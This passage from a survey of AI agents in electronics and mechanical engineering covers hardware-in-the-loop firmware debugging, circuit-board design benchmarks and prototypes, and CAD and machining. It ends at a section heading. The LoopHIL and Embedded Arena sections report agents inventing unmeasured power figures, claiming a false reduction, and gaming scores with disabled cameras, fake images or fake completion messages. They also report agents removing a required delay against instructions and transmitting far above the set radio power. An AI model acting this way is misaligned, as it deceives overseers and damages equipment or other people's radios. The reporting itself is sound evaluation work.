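Shah and colleagues also repeated the first backscatter task and asked agents to examine the tag's pin with the logic analyser. Completions rose from four to five of six with LoopHIL and fell from three to two without it, but changes of one run could easily be chance. There was a clearer difference in analyser use, as every agent with LoopHIL used it but only two of the six without LoopHIL captured anything. One agent without LoopHIL found that the tag's processor was not running but blamed the wiring.

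Agents using LoopHIL did much worse when the hardest task also required them to reduce the tag's power consumption after getting the link to work. Their completions fell from five of six to one of six, while agents without LoopHIL completed two of six.

Part of the reason was that the additional work had to fit into the same time limit. Each power-saving change could also shift the tag's timing, and the software decoder in LoopHIL's ladder tolerates larger timing errors than the commercial receiver, the CC1310. An agent could therefore pass every check on the ladder with firmware whose packets the CC1310 would not decode. In one run, the receiver stopped decoding packets after the agent moved packet generation from the processor to a separate data-transfer circuit, and the agent had to undo the change.

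Five of the six runs that measured power reduced it, by 19% to 96%, and the tag still sent valid packets. The largest reductions came from letting the microcontroller sleep between packets. But in three other runs the agent reported power figures it had never measured, and in one run it reported a reduction although the tag's power use had gone up.

### Fitting a neural network onto a small chip

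Many engineering jobs, unlike building a radio link, have no clear finish and consist of improving something step by step. *Embedded Arena* (Zhang, Le Metzger and colleagues, June 2026) gave agents jobs of this kind. The main one was to shrink a neural network to fit on a microcontroller while keeping it as accurate as possible. Popular ready-made networks are hundreds or thousands of times too large.

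In each round, the agent submits a new version of the network or the firmware. The harness compiles it, flashes it onto a real board, runs it and measures the result. The agent then receives a text summary and tries again, up to ten times. In one round of a power-saving task, the summary showed that the firmware had processed five camera images and that the current had peaked at 21.25 mA, mostly during image capture and network setup.

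The researchers compared three levels of information. At the lowest level, agents learned only whether a version worked and its score. At the middle level, they also had datasheets and other documents selected by experts. At the highest, they also received details such as memory use, serial logs and the reasons for a failure. The table gives the average percentage of submitted versions that worked, across six models.

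| Job | Score only | With documents | With documents and detailed feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection on a MAX78000 | 0% | 3% | 28% |
| Speech transcription on an STM32N6 | 17% | 19% | 37% |
| Limiting peak current | 16% | 38% | 47% |
| Reducing total energy | 25% | 38% | 68% |
| Limiting heat at room temperature | 13% | 10% | 27% |
| Limiting heat on a warm surface | 10% | 17% | 33% |

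The MAX78000 was the hardest target. It can hold 442 kilobytes of network weights and supports few types of network layer. Even with the documents, Claude Opus 4.7 never got an object detector running on it without detailed feedback. With that feedback, 30% of its versions worked at a low reasoning setting and 50% at a high one.

Agents with detailed feedback had a working detector within three rounds. By the seventh, Gemini 3.1 Pro had passed the human experts' best result of 14.15 mAP, a score out of 100 for how accurately a detector finds and locates objects. Gemini eventually reached 18.03, and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 16.93. Zhang and colleagues say this kind of optimisation can take skilled engineers weeks for a single chip. Passing the experts' result in seven rounds is therefore impressive, although the comparison is with one human result on one task.

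The complete failure without detailed feedback was also specific to that task, and not every model failed even there. GPT-5.4 got 40% of its versions working on the MAX78000 with documents and a high reasoning setting. On the roomier STM32N6, Claude Opus 4.7 got 60% working at its low setting from scores alone. Three of the six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, never succeeded on the MAX78000, whatever information they received. All six are older than the strongest models in LoopHIL.

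Some of the useful feedback did not depend on a physical board. In the network-shrinking tasks, the researchers did not give agents the chip makers' compilers, because a shrunken network that compiles will usually run on the chip. Many failures involved unsupported layers or mismatched configuration files, which these compilers can detect. An agent helping an engineer would normally have the compiler, so Embedded Arena probably overstates how much a board helps in these tasks.

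### Power, heat and shortcuts

Power is harder to judge from code. The energy used in one cycle is the supply voltage multiplied by the average current and the cycle time, so a change that lowers the current can still drain more of the battery if it lengthens the cycle. Zhang and colleagues found that halving the clock of their camera board from 60 to 30 MHz reduced the average current by 14.4% but doubled the cycle time. Each cycle therefore uses 0.856 × 2 = 1.71 times as much energy.

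On the energy task, 68% of versions worked when agents had detailed feedback, including logs and current traces, compared with 38% when they had only the documents and a score. But the lowest peak current, 17.64 mA (down from 37.19 mA at the start), came from Claude Opus 4.7 with the documents and no detailed feedback. A good clock setting from the documentation could help just as much as that feedback.

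Detailed feedback helped GPT-5.4 cool an ESP32 board that was running a small language model. At room temperature, the board reached 55°C with the original firmware and stayed at about 32°C with GPT-5.4's best version. Other agents slowed the processor so much that it missed the 60-second deadline, and some then kept looking for a firmware bug instead of restoring the speed.

Some agents also tried to improve their scores without doing the work, by turning off the camera, feeding the network invented images, or writing firmware that printed a completion message without finishing the job. The researchers used a language model to detect these attempts from the logs and firmware, and checked its decisions by hand.

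### An elk camera and a speech wearable

Zhang and colleagues used the same loop on two practical projects. A farmer who manages 7,500 acres in the Pacific Northwest wanted to know when elk were entering the fields. His existing cameras needed new batteries every month under active use, cost about $10 each per month in data charges, and sent many pictures of other animals and moving plants.

The agent-compressed network recognised elk with 96.7% accuracy on a MAX78000. It used less than 36 milliwatts while running and 7 milliwatts on average, which a few square centimetres of solar panel can supply. A camera that recognises elk by itself also needs to send far fewer pictures. The team still has to make a weatherproof case and do long-term outdoor tests. The farmer's conventional cameras had failed after a few months when moisture got in.

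The project also had an electrical problem of a kind that datasheets seldom mention. The camera's radio chip did not communicate properly at first, so the team examined its signals with an oscilloscope. The microcontroller's signals were correct, but the first byte the radio returned after power-up was always wrong. The solution was to read and discard one byte at the start.

The other device is a head-worn recorder for studying how young children learn to speak. It has to run all day on a small battery without getting uncomfortably warm, and it transcribes speech sounds on the device so recordings need not go to the cloud. The compressed network that does the transcription had an 8.44% error rate on phonetic features, the properties that distinguish one speech sound from another. In a three-second demonstration, it separated a toddler's speech from a caregiver's reply but transcribed the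 first sound of the child's "can" as "v". The network was trained mostly on adult speech, and the researchers have not yet retrained it on recordings from the device.

### What engineers found on their own benches

Individual engineers have built much simpler versions of these test benches. In *Giving Claude Code a Logic Analyser*, Molloy (2026) connected an Analog Discovery, a small USB measuring instrument, to the pins of a Nordic development board. His Python script turned the measurements into text for Claude Code. In one evening in October, the measurements showed that the agent's changes had not had their intended effect in two firmware builds. They also revealed a 10-microsecond delay in the response to a button, which he says nobody would find by reading the source code.

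One of the measurements was wrong because the instrument had cut off a voltage at the top of its range, but the resulting number looked realistic. An agent that reads only numbers can easily accept such a value, so somebody has to know what the instrument can measure and what result to expect.

Molloy put the expected values in a file before taking any measurements. He also made Claude Code check that it was measuring the right firmware, since a correct edit has no effect if the board is still running an older build. A script stops the agent from finishing with a build it hasn't measured.

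*Using Codex with Hardware In The Loop for Microcontrollers* (tsp, March 2026) describes a small project on an Arduino-type board that communicates over Modbus, a protocol common in industrial equipment. Codex could flash the board, send it messages over the real cable and read its replies. The engineer noticed that a new device address took effect immediately, when it should have done so only after a restart. Codex reproduced the fault, logged the old and new addresses after each message, changed the code and confirmed on the board that the old address remained active until a restart.

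Codex did all of that without further help, but the engineer had spotted the problem and knew the correct behaviour. He had also made the design decisions, which he says usually takes an hour to half a day in such a project. He describes this project as very easy for the agent.

Letting a model make new recordings is more useful than giving it an existing one. *vibe debugging hardware*, an April 2026 account, describes testing a model on a motor-control signal, the contents of a chip's registers and part of a flight log. The model decoded the registers well and noticed that a clock was still switched off. But it "corrected" a timing measurement to the textbook value, even though the deviation from that value was the fault. Once it had guessed that a problem came from a wrong baud rate, it interpreted every later clue to fit that guess. It also invented faults in recordings of healthy signals.

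The author suggests letting the model operate the logic analyser, so that a new measurement can show when a guess is wrong. This is sensible, but the author describes it only as a possibility and gives no test results. LoopHIL provides some support, as its agents used the analyser much more reliably when it was provided as a ready-made tool.

Instrument makers already support testing by agents on real devices. Saleae, whose analyser is part of the LoopHIL bench, provides instructions for connecting its products to Claude Code and Codex. In Texas Instruments' two-minute video *Smarter Hardware Debugging with CCStudio™* (July 2026), an AI system investigates a program that produces no serial output. It chooses a pin to probe, captures the signal and traces the fault to the source code. The video is a seller's demonstration, so it doesn't show how often the method works.

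An agent can also inspect a device through a debug probe, which connects to a port built into the chip and can pause the processor and read memory even after the firmware has crashed. The probe can flash new firmware too, without anyone touching the board. Molloy chose a board with a built-in probe because his cheaper one needs someone to double-tap a tiny reset button before every flash, so an agent couldn't work on it overnight unless a person stayed.

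A person still has to connect the wires. In LoopHIL, people had connected the analyser to the correct pin and described the connections in the prompt. Software can select one of the analyser's channels, but it can't move a clip to another pin or detect that the clip has fallen off.

### Limits on what an agent can do to equipment

An agent with a transmitter can interfere with other people's radios. The prompt for LoopHIL's carrier task specified 0 dBm, which is 1 milliwatt. Agents without the harness transmitted up to about 19 decibels more, or about 79 times the requested power.

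Every run with LoopHIL used the requested power because the limits were in code that the agent couldn't change. The harness checks frequency, power and the share of time spent transmitting before any command reaches a device. For the tag, it calculates emissions from the settings declared in the firmware. These checks prevent many mistakes, but firmware that doesn't follow its declared settings could still exceed a limit.

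Instructions alone did not work in Embedded Arena either. The original MAX78000 firmware waited two seconds after starting up so that a debug probe could connect before the chip went into deep sleep. The prompt told agents to keep this delay, but some removed it to save power. The board then locked its debugging port, and someone had to reset the board by hand.

Molloy addresses a similar risk with a settings file that lists what Claude Code may do freely, what it must ask about and what it must never do. On larger machines, existing safety systems can limit what an agent does. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026), an agent operates a machine that deposits thin layers of metal, and interlocks block the same unsafe actions whether a human operator or the agent attempts them. The interlocks protect the machine but don't assess the coating, which researchers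 have to measure separately.

An agent's own judgement is a poor replacement for such limits, at least in small models. In *ElecSafety*, Yang, Wang and Liu (2026) asked six open-weight models whether proposed actions were safe for particular microcontroller boards. For example, a 9-volt supply is safe for the power input of an Arduino Due but exceeds the 5.5-volt maximum of an Arduino MKR WiFi 1010. The best model answered 69.5% of the questions correctly when it had the board's rules, while calling every action hazardous would have scored 48%. The models had particular trouble with values close to a limit and with questions that left out a necessary fact. The largest model had only 12 billion parameters, so a frontier model might do much better. But acting on a wrong answer can destroy the board before the agent gets any feedback.

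## Can agents design circuit boards that work when built?

In the experiments on real devices, people had designed and wired the boards before an agent worked on them. An agent that designs the board itself makes many more decisions and finds out about its mistakes much later. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 designed three small devices that worked when engineers built them, and a hobbyist had similar success with a fourth. Six months earlier, the best agent had scored below 5% on a benchmark that simulates finished boards. The newer results are progress, but they come from only four fairly simple boards, and Anthropic was involved in three of them.

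### From a request to a working board

Suppose a customer wants the temperature logger as a finished product. The designer first turns the request into requirements, such as how often the logger takes a reading, how long its battery lasts and how large it can be. The designer then chooses the parts, including the supporting components that most chips need and that their datasheets describe. A distributor must have everything in stock. Finally, the designer draws the schematic, which should include the 7.3728 MHz crystal.

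Two traces (the thin copper strips that connect the pins) can't cross on the same layer of a board, so a designer often takes one of them to another layer through a via, a small metal-lined hole. If the parts are badly placed, routing the traces can be impossible until the designer moves the parts.

Design software runs two kinds of automatic check. An electrical rule check scans the schematic for mistakes, such as two outputs joined together. A design rule check scans the layout for mistakes, such as traces too close together for the factory to make reliably. The factory then fabricates the bare board, a person or machine solders on the parts, and bring-up begins.

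Most tests of AI models cover only part of this sequence. *HWE-Bench* (Qiu, Xiao and Pan, 2026) asks models for a schematic. EEBench, discussed in *Can AI Now Design PCBs That Just Work?* (Posch, 2026), also stops at the circuit. *PCBWorld* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies only routing. *EDA Bench* (2026) requires the files for a complete board, but the board is never made. The trial in Anthropic's *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026) ran from a short request to a built device. PCB Gym, an internal test reported alongside that trial, covers placement and routing, as does a video demonstration that OpenAI released in September.

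| Test | Agent starts with | Agent produces | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| HWE-Bench | Requirements and datasheets | Schematic | Rule checks and simulation |
| EEBench | A circuit design task | Circuit | Simulation and cost of parts |
| PCBWorld | An unrouted board | Routing | Measures calculated by the design software |
| PCB Gym | Not public | Placement and routing | Internal score |
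| OpenAI's demonstration | Finished schematic | Placement and routing | A video |
| EDA Bench | Description of an existing board | Complete board files | Simulation |
| Anthropic's trial | Short request | Complete design and firmware | Working prototypes |

### Three devices from Claude Fable 5.2

Anthropic ran its trial with Diode Computers, a Brooklyn company that uses AI to design and make circuit boards. According to Diode's Ur Rehman, customers use its boards in test stands, planes and robots. Diode is Anthropic's partner rather than an outside tester, and had earlier helped it train Claude on simple electronics tasks, such as working out which supporting parts a chip needs.

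Claude Fable 5.2 had to design a speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet. According to the news summary *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 built 3 devices on Higgs Field* (Rhodes, 2026), the speakerphone was to be a puck that plugs into a computer over USB-C, with microphones, a speaker, Bluetooth and an antenna formed from the board's own copper. Claude wrote the specification, drew the schematic, placed the parts and routed the copper. It also designed a case for 3D printing, wrote the firmware and prepared the parts list. Engineers then assembled the prototypes and ran the firmware, following Claude's directions.

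Anthropic reports that all three prototypes "worked without any fixes to their circuitry", which is a good result for a first version. But the claim covers only changes to the circuitry after the boards were made. It would still be true if Claude had corrected the firmware several times during bring-up, if somebody had needed to file down a case, or if the circuits had changed many times before the boards went to the factory.

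EconoTimes' *Diode Computers Builds Three Devices From Claude Fable 5.2 Designs* (2026) reports that Claude moved some of the speakerphone's signals to other pins of a chip, which relieved a crowded area and freed space on the board. Many microcontroller pins can do more than one job, so a designer can often untangle two traces by swapping their signals. But the schematic has to change too, and usually the firmware, or the device will read the wrong pin. An agent that handles the layout, schematic and firmware can update all three at once, while in a company the same swap might need agreement between two or three people.

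On the hub, Claude routed the USB and Ethernet connections first, one pair of traces at a time, and redrew paths where connections crossed. USB and Ethernet send a signal as the difference between the voltages on two traces, so the two should be nearly the same length and a constant distance apart. These pairs are much easier to route while the board is empty. According to Rhodes, Fable 5.2 also prioritized traces that carry high currents or signals sensitive to noise. Earlier Claude models had trouble fitting the components together, putting supporting parts too far from their chips and sometimes turning connectors the wrong way round.

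Fable 5.2 scored 69% on PCB Gym, an internal test, against 25% for Fable 5, EconoTimes reports. Outsiders can't inspect the test, so it is hard to know how difficult its boards are or how much credit a partly correct layout receives. If 69% were the chance of getting a board right, Claude would get three out of three right about one time in three (0.69³ ≈ 0.33). The three working prototypes are therefore compatible with a model that still fails on nearly a third of boards.

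Anthropic describes the devices as early prototypes. The speakerphone has worked through weeks of use, but the company doesn't know how any of the three will hold up over a longer period or whether they would pass commercial certification.

### Benchmarks for circuits and schematics

Posch recalls that the electronics site Hackaday tried language models on circuit design in 2024 and concluded that engineers might as well do the work by hand. HWE-Bench shows that models were still very unreliable with schematics well after that.

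Qiu and colleagues took 300 designs from GitHub and OSHWLab, a site where people share electronics projects, and collected 2,914 datasheets for the parts. The designs include consumer gadgets, car electronics and medical equipment, and about half have between 51 and 100 component pins. For each design, a model received the relevant datasheets and a description of what the circuit should do. Following a fixed series of prompts, the model divided the circuit into modules, assigned parts to them, connected the pins inside each module and joined the modules into a netlist, a list of all the circuit's connections.

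A program checked the netlist for wiring errors, such as a data line connected to the wrong kind of pin. LTspice, a widely used circuit simulator, then calculated how the voltages and currents would change over time. A design passed this stage if nothing would be damaged and the important voltages and currents stayed within set limits.

The best model had an overall pass rate of 8.15%. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which newer models have since replaced. Qiu and colleagues conclude that models can read the documentation but lack physical intuition. That may be right, but a model could also score this badly just by making occasional slips. Suppose a circuit has 75 connections, all of which have to be right, and that mistakes occur independently:

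chance of a correct circuit = (share of connections the model gets right)⁷⁵

On a circuit with about 75 connections, a model that gets 97% of connections right would produce a correct circuit only 10% of the time. At 99.5%, it would succeed 69% of the time. These figures are rough, because real mistakes tend to cluster and some do no harm. They are still a reason to distrust old scores in this field, since a small gain in accuracy could take a model from nearly useless to fairly good.

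Results on EEBench are more recent and much higher. The benchmark has 13 tasks in analog and digital circuit design, graded by simulation. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 69.3%, give or take 10 points, and Claude Opus 5 did about as well at greater cost. Quilter's *Can LLMs Design PCBs?* (2026) reports that technical performance counts for 65% of the score and the cost of the parts, compared with a reference list, for 35%.

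This weighting makes the total hard to interpret. If it is a simple weighted average, a score of 69.3 could come from perfect circuits with a cost score of 12 (0.65 × 100 + 0.35 × 12 ≈ 69), or from a technical score of 53 with the cheapest possible parts. An engineer could use an expensive circuit that works as a decent first draft, but would have little use for a cheap one that doesn't work.

EEBench also belongs to a company with a commercial interest in its findings, atopile, which makes software for describing circuit boards in code and designed it with AI agents in mind. EEBench mainly argues that ordinary design programs keep models from showing all their knowledge of electronics. This argument favors atopile's product, but it is plausible, because a language model can edit a line of code more easily than it can drag a wire across a screen. Diode also uses code, with a programming language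 for schematics called Zener, as Anthropic's *Making Claude a better electrical engineer* (2025) explains.

### Routing and complete board files

Ordinary software has routed boards since the 1970s. The first commercial autorouters used a method that C. Y. Lee of Bell Labs published in 1961. The program divides the board into a grid and numbers each free square by how many steps it is from the starting pin. When the numbers reach the target pin, the program follows them back down to the start, which gives the shortest free path for that connection. But each finished trace blocks squares that later connections may need, so the order in which connections are routed matters a great deal. If the parts are badly placed, it may be impossible to route every connection.

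PCBWorld tests whether agents can route boards inside KiCad, a free program for designing them. The agent issues KiCad's routing commands and receives the results of KiCad's design rule check. The accompanying benchmark includes 679 real open-source boards. Song and colleagues found that agents with this feedback consistently did better than language models that had to produce the routing without it. Conventional rule-based routers still did better than the learned methods, although one reinforcement learning system, which was not a language model, came close on real boards after training only on artificial ones. An agent may therefore do best to call an existing router and concentrate on placing the components.

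Much of *PCB-Bench* (2026) consists of about 3,700 text exercises on placement and routing. EDA Bench is closer to the practical job because its agents have to design a whole board. Its 35 tasks are based on public designs, ranging from a small USB-C adapter to large baseboards that hold a computer module. An agent receives a description and has to write a KiCad project for a board that behaves like the original at its external connectors, but it may use different parts and routes.

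The grader reads the copper from the board file, estimates the electrical effects of the traces, applies simulated signals to the connectors and measures the response. Certain faults limit the score whatever else the agent got right:

- swapped pins on an external connector
- short circuits
- connections with no copper
- missing chips, or chips with no power
- missing or invalid pairs of high-speed traces
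- copper that a factory could not realistically make

The anonymous paper *EDA Bench* tested its grader on original and altered designs. All 35 original designs scored 100%, while versions with essential circuitry removed scored no more than 15%. Renaming the parts of a USB-C board did not change its score, but making its traces unrealistically thin reduced the score to 35% or less. Low scores are therefore unlikely to result from the grader rejecting good boards because they are unfamiliar.

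The results below date from May 2026. All the agents had web access, and harder boards count for more in the score.

| Model and reasoning setting | Score | Board files the grader could read |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, low | 1.24% | 31 of 35 |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 2.79% | 35 of 35 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 2.93% | 11 of 35 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 4.58% | 21 of 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 1.13% | 1 of 35 |
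| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 0% | 0 of 35 |

At its medium setting, GPT-5.5 produced a readable file every time, but hardly any of the boards would have worked. *EDA Bench* was meant to expose this failure, in which a board file looks plausible and opens normally in the design software but doesn't describe a working circuit. Each task had only one run, so the differences between settings may be partly luck.

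Board difficulty only partly explains the scores. At the extra-high setting, GPT-5.5 averaged 13.75% on the medium boards, 7.08% on the hard ones and 2.00% on the extreme ones, but the published averages imply that it scored less than 2% on the seven easiest. A simple adapter consists of little more than the connections between two connectors, so swapping pins can lose most of the points.

Without web access, GPT-5.5 produced no file that the grader could read, even at its highest setting. The agents with web access may have copied parts of the original projects, which are all public, or looked up how KiCad files work. If they looked up the format, the scores partly reflect trouble with KiCad files, which a better tool could fix without making the model any better at electronics.

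It is therefore hard to say how much of the difference between the EDA Bench results in May and Anthropic's prototypes in November comes from better models. Fable 5.2 is newer than any model in the table, but its task was also easier in one respect, because its speakerphone did not have to match the connectors of an existing board. Running Fable 5.2 on the 35 EDA Bench tasks would help settle the question.

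### The objection from layout

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 4, 2026 with a video of the model laying out a printed circuit board (PCB) in KiCad. The 15-second video compresses a run of 2 minutes and 54 seconds. Astra received a finished schematic, placed the components and routed the copper. OpenAI called the result a "manufacturable PCB" but published no score for board design. The closest benchmark in the launch post was BenchCAD, which tests mechanical modelling.

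Quilter replied four days later. It sells automatic layout software, so it competes with any general-purpose model that can lay out boards. It pointed out that "manufacturable" means only that a factory can make the board, and that engineers learned long ago not to trust autorouters just because a factory can make the boards they produce. A board can have every connection in place and pass its design rule check but fail because of how the copper behaves electrically.

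The logger's microcontroller has a small capacitor near its power pin, which supplies the chip when it suddenly needs more current. The trace between them has inductance, meaning that it opposes quick changes in current. A rough figure for a thin trace is 1 nanohenry per millimetre. Suppose the chip's current rises by 50 milliamps in one nanosecond:

voltage drop = inductance × change in current ÷ time

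With the capacitor 2 mm away, the voltage drop is 2 nH × 0.05 A ÷ 1 ns, or 0.1 volts. At 20 mm it is 1 volt, which could easily make a 3.3-volt chip misbehave. Both layouts have the same schematic, and both can pass the design rule check. Earlier Claude models made this kind of mistake when they put supporting parts too far from their chips.

Slots in the ground copper cause similar trouble. At high frequencies, most of the current sent along a trace returns through the ground layer directly beneath it. If that layer has a slot, the current has to go around the slot, forming a loop that emits and picks up interference. An ordinary design rule check (DRC) does not flag a slot of legal width. "What DRC misses about EMC", a column in the December issue of the trade magazine Printed Circuit Design & Fab (2026), covers this subject. EMC, or electromagnetic compatibility, is a device's ability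 to work without disturbing other equipment or being disturbed by it.

Quilter then argues that language models are badly suited to layout for four reasons. They place the components first and route the connections afterwards, although a placement can be judged only by trying to route it. They do poorly on geometry tests, including one where none of 19 leading models reached 50% on the hardest problems. They learn mostly from published material, and few professional board designs are public. Finally, writing a board file doesn't involve calculating what the circuit will do.

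Quilter accepts that an agent could call other programs for that calculation, just as it runs Python for arithmetic. A field solver, for instance, computes a trace's electrical behaviour from its shape and the materials around it. But the agent would still have to use the solver's results to improve the geometry, which Quilter thinks is what language models do worst. Quilter's own software checks the physics of many candidate layouts while it generates them. Quilter acknowledges that its evidence for this approach is also self-published, though it includes Project Speedrun, a computer board that was built.

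### How well the objection holds up

Quilter was right about the Astra video. It shows copper appearing between pins, which is no evidence that the board would work. It doesn't show whether the capacitors were close enough or the ground layer was intact.

Quilter's more general argument has held up less well. When routing became crowded on the speakerphone, Fable 5.2 went back and changed the pins, revising an earlier decision based on what it had learned from the routing. The PCB Gym score rose by 44 points from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, which suggests that geometry was a weakness of particular models more than a permanent limit. All three boards also worked, though Quilter's account gave little reason to expect that from a general-purpose model two months later.

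The November prototypes are weaker evidence about whether agents can design boards for high-speed signals. The hub has both USB and Ethernet, but slower signals tolerate much larger layout errors. Signals travel about 15 cm per nanosecond along a typical board, so if one trace of a pair is 3 mm longer than the other, its half of the signal arrives about 20 picoseconds late.

| Connection | Time per symbol | Delay from 3 mm, as a share of one symbol |
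|---|---|---|
| USB 2.0 at its top speed, 480 Mb/s | 2,083 picoseconds | 1% |
| Data-centre link at 224 Gb/s | about 9 picoseconds | 220% |

A symbol is one voltage level on the wire, and the data-centre link uses four levels so that each symbol carries two bits. The mismatch hardly matters on the USB connection, but on the faster link it would put one half of the signal more than two symbols behind the other, and the receiver could not decode it. An engineer can add a length-matching rule to the design software, but has to know the right limit. An article in the same issue of Printed Circuit Design & Fab covers the extra checks that layout engineers should run on boards at 112 and 224 Gb/s.

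Engineers who have tried language models with KiCad report a similar limit. In September, before Fable 5.2, a forum member quoted by Quilter called the combination "moderately good at PCB design but still very bad with high frequency signals". A Hackaday commenter said they had made three modest boards with AI, and all worked the first time.

*Eurorack wavetable polysynth designed by Claude Fable 5.2* (Svensson, 2026) describes the best-documented independent build, from the end of November. Svensson asked Claude for a synthesizer module that would play chords from the signals of a music keyboard, with a display, a filter, reverb and a panel about 6 cm wide if possible. In about half an hour of work, Claude designed the board, wrote the software and chose parts from four suppliers. Svensson had previously needed several evenings for simpler boards, partly because of the design software.

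Before the board went to the factory, Svensson measured the components because the documentation lacked some dimensions, and the measurements led to a small revision. An agent without hands could not have taken these measurements, and the parts might not have fitted the original board. The boards arrived in about a week, Svensson soldered on the parts using a guide that Claude had written, and the module worked when powered up. The only damage was to a resistor, which blew because Svensson's multimeter was on the wrong setting.

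Svensson had set aside the whole weekend for repairs, so the result was better than expected. But Svensson says the project was not particularly advanced. A ready-made processor board, the Daisy Seed3, performs most of the device's functions, and Claude's board mainly supplies it with power and connects it to the controls and audio sockets. The knobs are so crowded that Svensson calls the ergonomics terrible, a flaw no electrical test would have caught.

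This build is useful evidence because neither Anthropic nor Diode was involved and because Svensson published the design files. But it is only one board, and people are probably more likely to write about a board that works than one that doesn't. Together, the builds show that a current model can lay out a small, moderately fast board well enough for it to work. They don't show how often it succeeds or whether it can lay out a high-speed board.

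### What remains untested

A working prototype is an early step towards a product. Posch notes that most boards have to work under unusual conditions, and that several independent engineers check them before a company commits to a production run. A quick prototype for a single project does not have to meet either requirement.

The next step for the speakerphone is certification. Test laboratories measure the interference a device emits, and a design can work perfectly on a desk while emitting too much. The speakerphone combines a Bluetooth antenna made of board copper with a USB cable, which can also act as an antenna. These features are normal, but they make it hard to predict whether the device will pass just because it works. Simulated benchmarks can't show whether it will pass either, and *EDA Bench* states that its score is no substitute for a regulatory review or a thermal analysis.

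Reliability takes longer to establish. Weeks of use will reveal a chip that overheats badly, but not a solder joint that cracks after two winters in an attic. A professional quoted by Quilter says that if a hardware fault is discovered a year after delivery, the customer may sue and newspapers may cover it. Software companies can usually release a fix the next day.

A design can work as a prototype but fail in some copies because components vary slightly. A circuit with too little margin might fail in one unit out of 50. The manufacturer Svensson used has a minimum order of five boards. If all five were assembled, there would be about a 90% chance (0.98⁵) that none showed the fault. A production run of 10,000 would contain around 200 bad units. Neither Anthropic's trial nor Svensson's module tests for this.

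Dense boards are the largest gap in what agents have shown they can design. Powerful processors often have hundreds of contacts in a grid on their underside, and each contact needs a route out between its neighbours, usually over many layers. The forum member who found language models bad at high frequencies also called them "not great" with chips packaged this way. Svensson avoided the problem by buying the processor on a finished board, which is a common and sensible choice. The extreme tasks in EDA Bench include large baseboards and dense computer boards, and GPT-5.5 averaged 2% on them even though its files only had to work in simulation.

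## Can agents design mechanical parts that can be made and assembled?

By November 2026, the best models could rebuild standard mechanical parts fairly accurately from pictures and write machining programs that cut most of a part's surface correctly in simulation. There is much less evidence that a factory could make and assemble the parts they design, because almost all the tests grade computer files rather than physical parts. The most detailed physical example is a device that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra designed, which still needed several rounds of changes before mass production.

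### Writing a part as code

Engineers usually draw parts with a mouse in computer-aided design (CAD) software, but agents more often write a program, for example with CadQuery, a free Python library. To make a lid for the temperature logger's case, the program might draw a rectangle of 60 by 40 mm, thicken it to 5 mm and cut four 3.4 mm screw holes. The library calculates the exact faces and edges of the solid and saves them in a file that other CAD software can open.

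The agent can run the program, look at a rendered image, measure the result and try again within seconds, much as it would with the online shop. If the program places the holes 5 mm from the edges, they will stay 5 mm from the edges when the agent makes the lid wider. Engineers call a model like this parametric because a few numbers control the whole shape.

But CadQuery reports an error only when it can't construct the shape. *Foundation Models for Automatic CAD Generation* (2026) warns that a CAD script can run without error and still produce wrong dimensions or leave out features. For example, a lid with its holes 2 mm too close together is a valid solid, but the screws won't go in.

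### From a shape to a part

Even a correct solid model defines only a part's shape and leaves out, for instance, its material. A clip that bends easily in nylon could snap in a more brittle plastic.

The factory's tools also have to reach every surface. A milling machine cuts metal with a rotating cutter. Suppose the logger's case has a pocket 12 mm wide and 40 mm deep, and the machinist has a 6 mm wide cutter that sticks out 25 mm from a 40 mm wide holder. At a depth of 25 mm, the holder hits the top of the case, leaving 15 mm uncut. The round cutter also leaves a 3 mm radius in each inside corner, so a component with square corners won't fit tightly into them.

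*MillBill* (2026), which describes an agent for programming milling machines, uses a simple test of reach:

height of the part's highest nearby surface − height of the point to cut ≤ exposed length of the cutter

"Nearby" means within the holder's radius minus the cutter's radius, which here is 20 − 3 = 17 mm. In a 12 mm wide pocket, every point on the floor is within 17 mm of the top of the case. The top is 40 mm above the floor, which exceeds the 25 mm limit, so the floor fails the test. If the pocket were 60 mm wide, the holder would fit inside it and the cutter could reach the middle of the floor, but not the strip beside the walls.

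The machine also has to hold the part still. A vice needs two parallel faces to grip, and a finished part may not have any, so machinists often leave extra metal for the vice and cut it off last. Thin walls can bend in the vice and spring back afterwards. Each time the machinist turns the part over to reach another side, it sits in a slightly different position, so holes drilled from opposite sides may not line up.

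All of this affects the price. Every extra set-up takes a machinist's time, and a hole that has to be more accurate than a drill can manage needs another operation, such as reaming, which enlarges it slightly to an exact size. The best process also depends on the quantity. For five lids, 3D printing is probably cheapest. For 10,000, a company would pay for an injection mould, but the lid would then need slightly sloping walls to come out of the mould, so a design that suits one process may not suit another.

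### Five good parts that jam

No machine makes every part exactly the same size, so a drawing gives each important dimension a tolerance, the amount by which it may differ from the stated value. Suppose five spacers, each 10 mm thick with a tolerance of 0.1 mm either way, have to fit side by side in a slot exactly 50.3 mm wide.

In the worst case, all five are 10.1 mm thick. The stack then measures 50.5 mm and jams. But this will rarely happen if the errors are independent, because a thick spacer will often sit next to a thin one. Engineers estimate the likely spread by adding the squares of the tolerances and taking the square root:

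worst case: 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 mm

root-sum-square: √(5 × 0.1²) ≈ 0.22 mm

If nearly all the spacers are within 0.1 mm of 10 mm, nearly all the stacks will be within about 0.22 mm of 50 mm and will fit. Even if every thickness from 9.9 to 10.1 mm were equally likely, only one stack in 120 would jam.

But errors in a factory often aren't independent. A worn cutter removes slightly too little metal every time, so it might make a whole batch of spacers 0.07 mm too thick. Each spacer passes inspection, but every stack from that batch measures 50.35 mm and jams.

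An engineer could guarantee a fit by reducing the tolerance to 0.06 mm, but this would make the spacers more expensive. Widening the slot to 50.5 mm would also guarantee a fit, but the thinnest permitted stack, at 49.5 mm, would then have 1 mm of room to rattle. The right choice depends on what the assembly is for and how the factory makes the spacers, and even a perfect CAD model of one spacer doesn't include that information.

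### BenchCAD and the right shape

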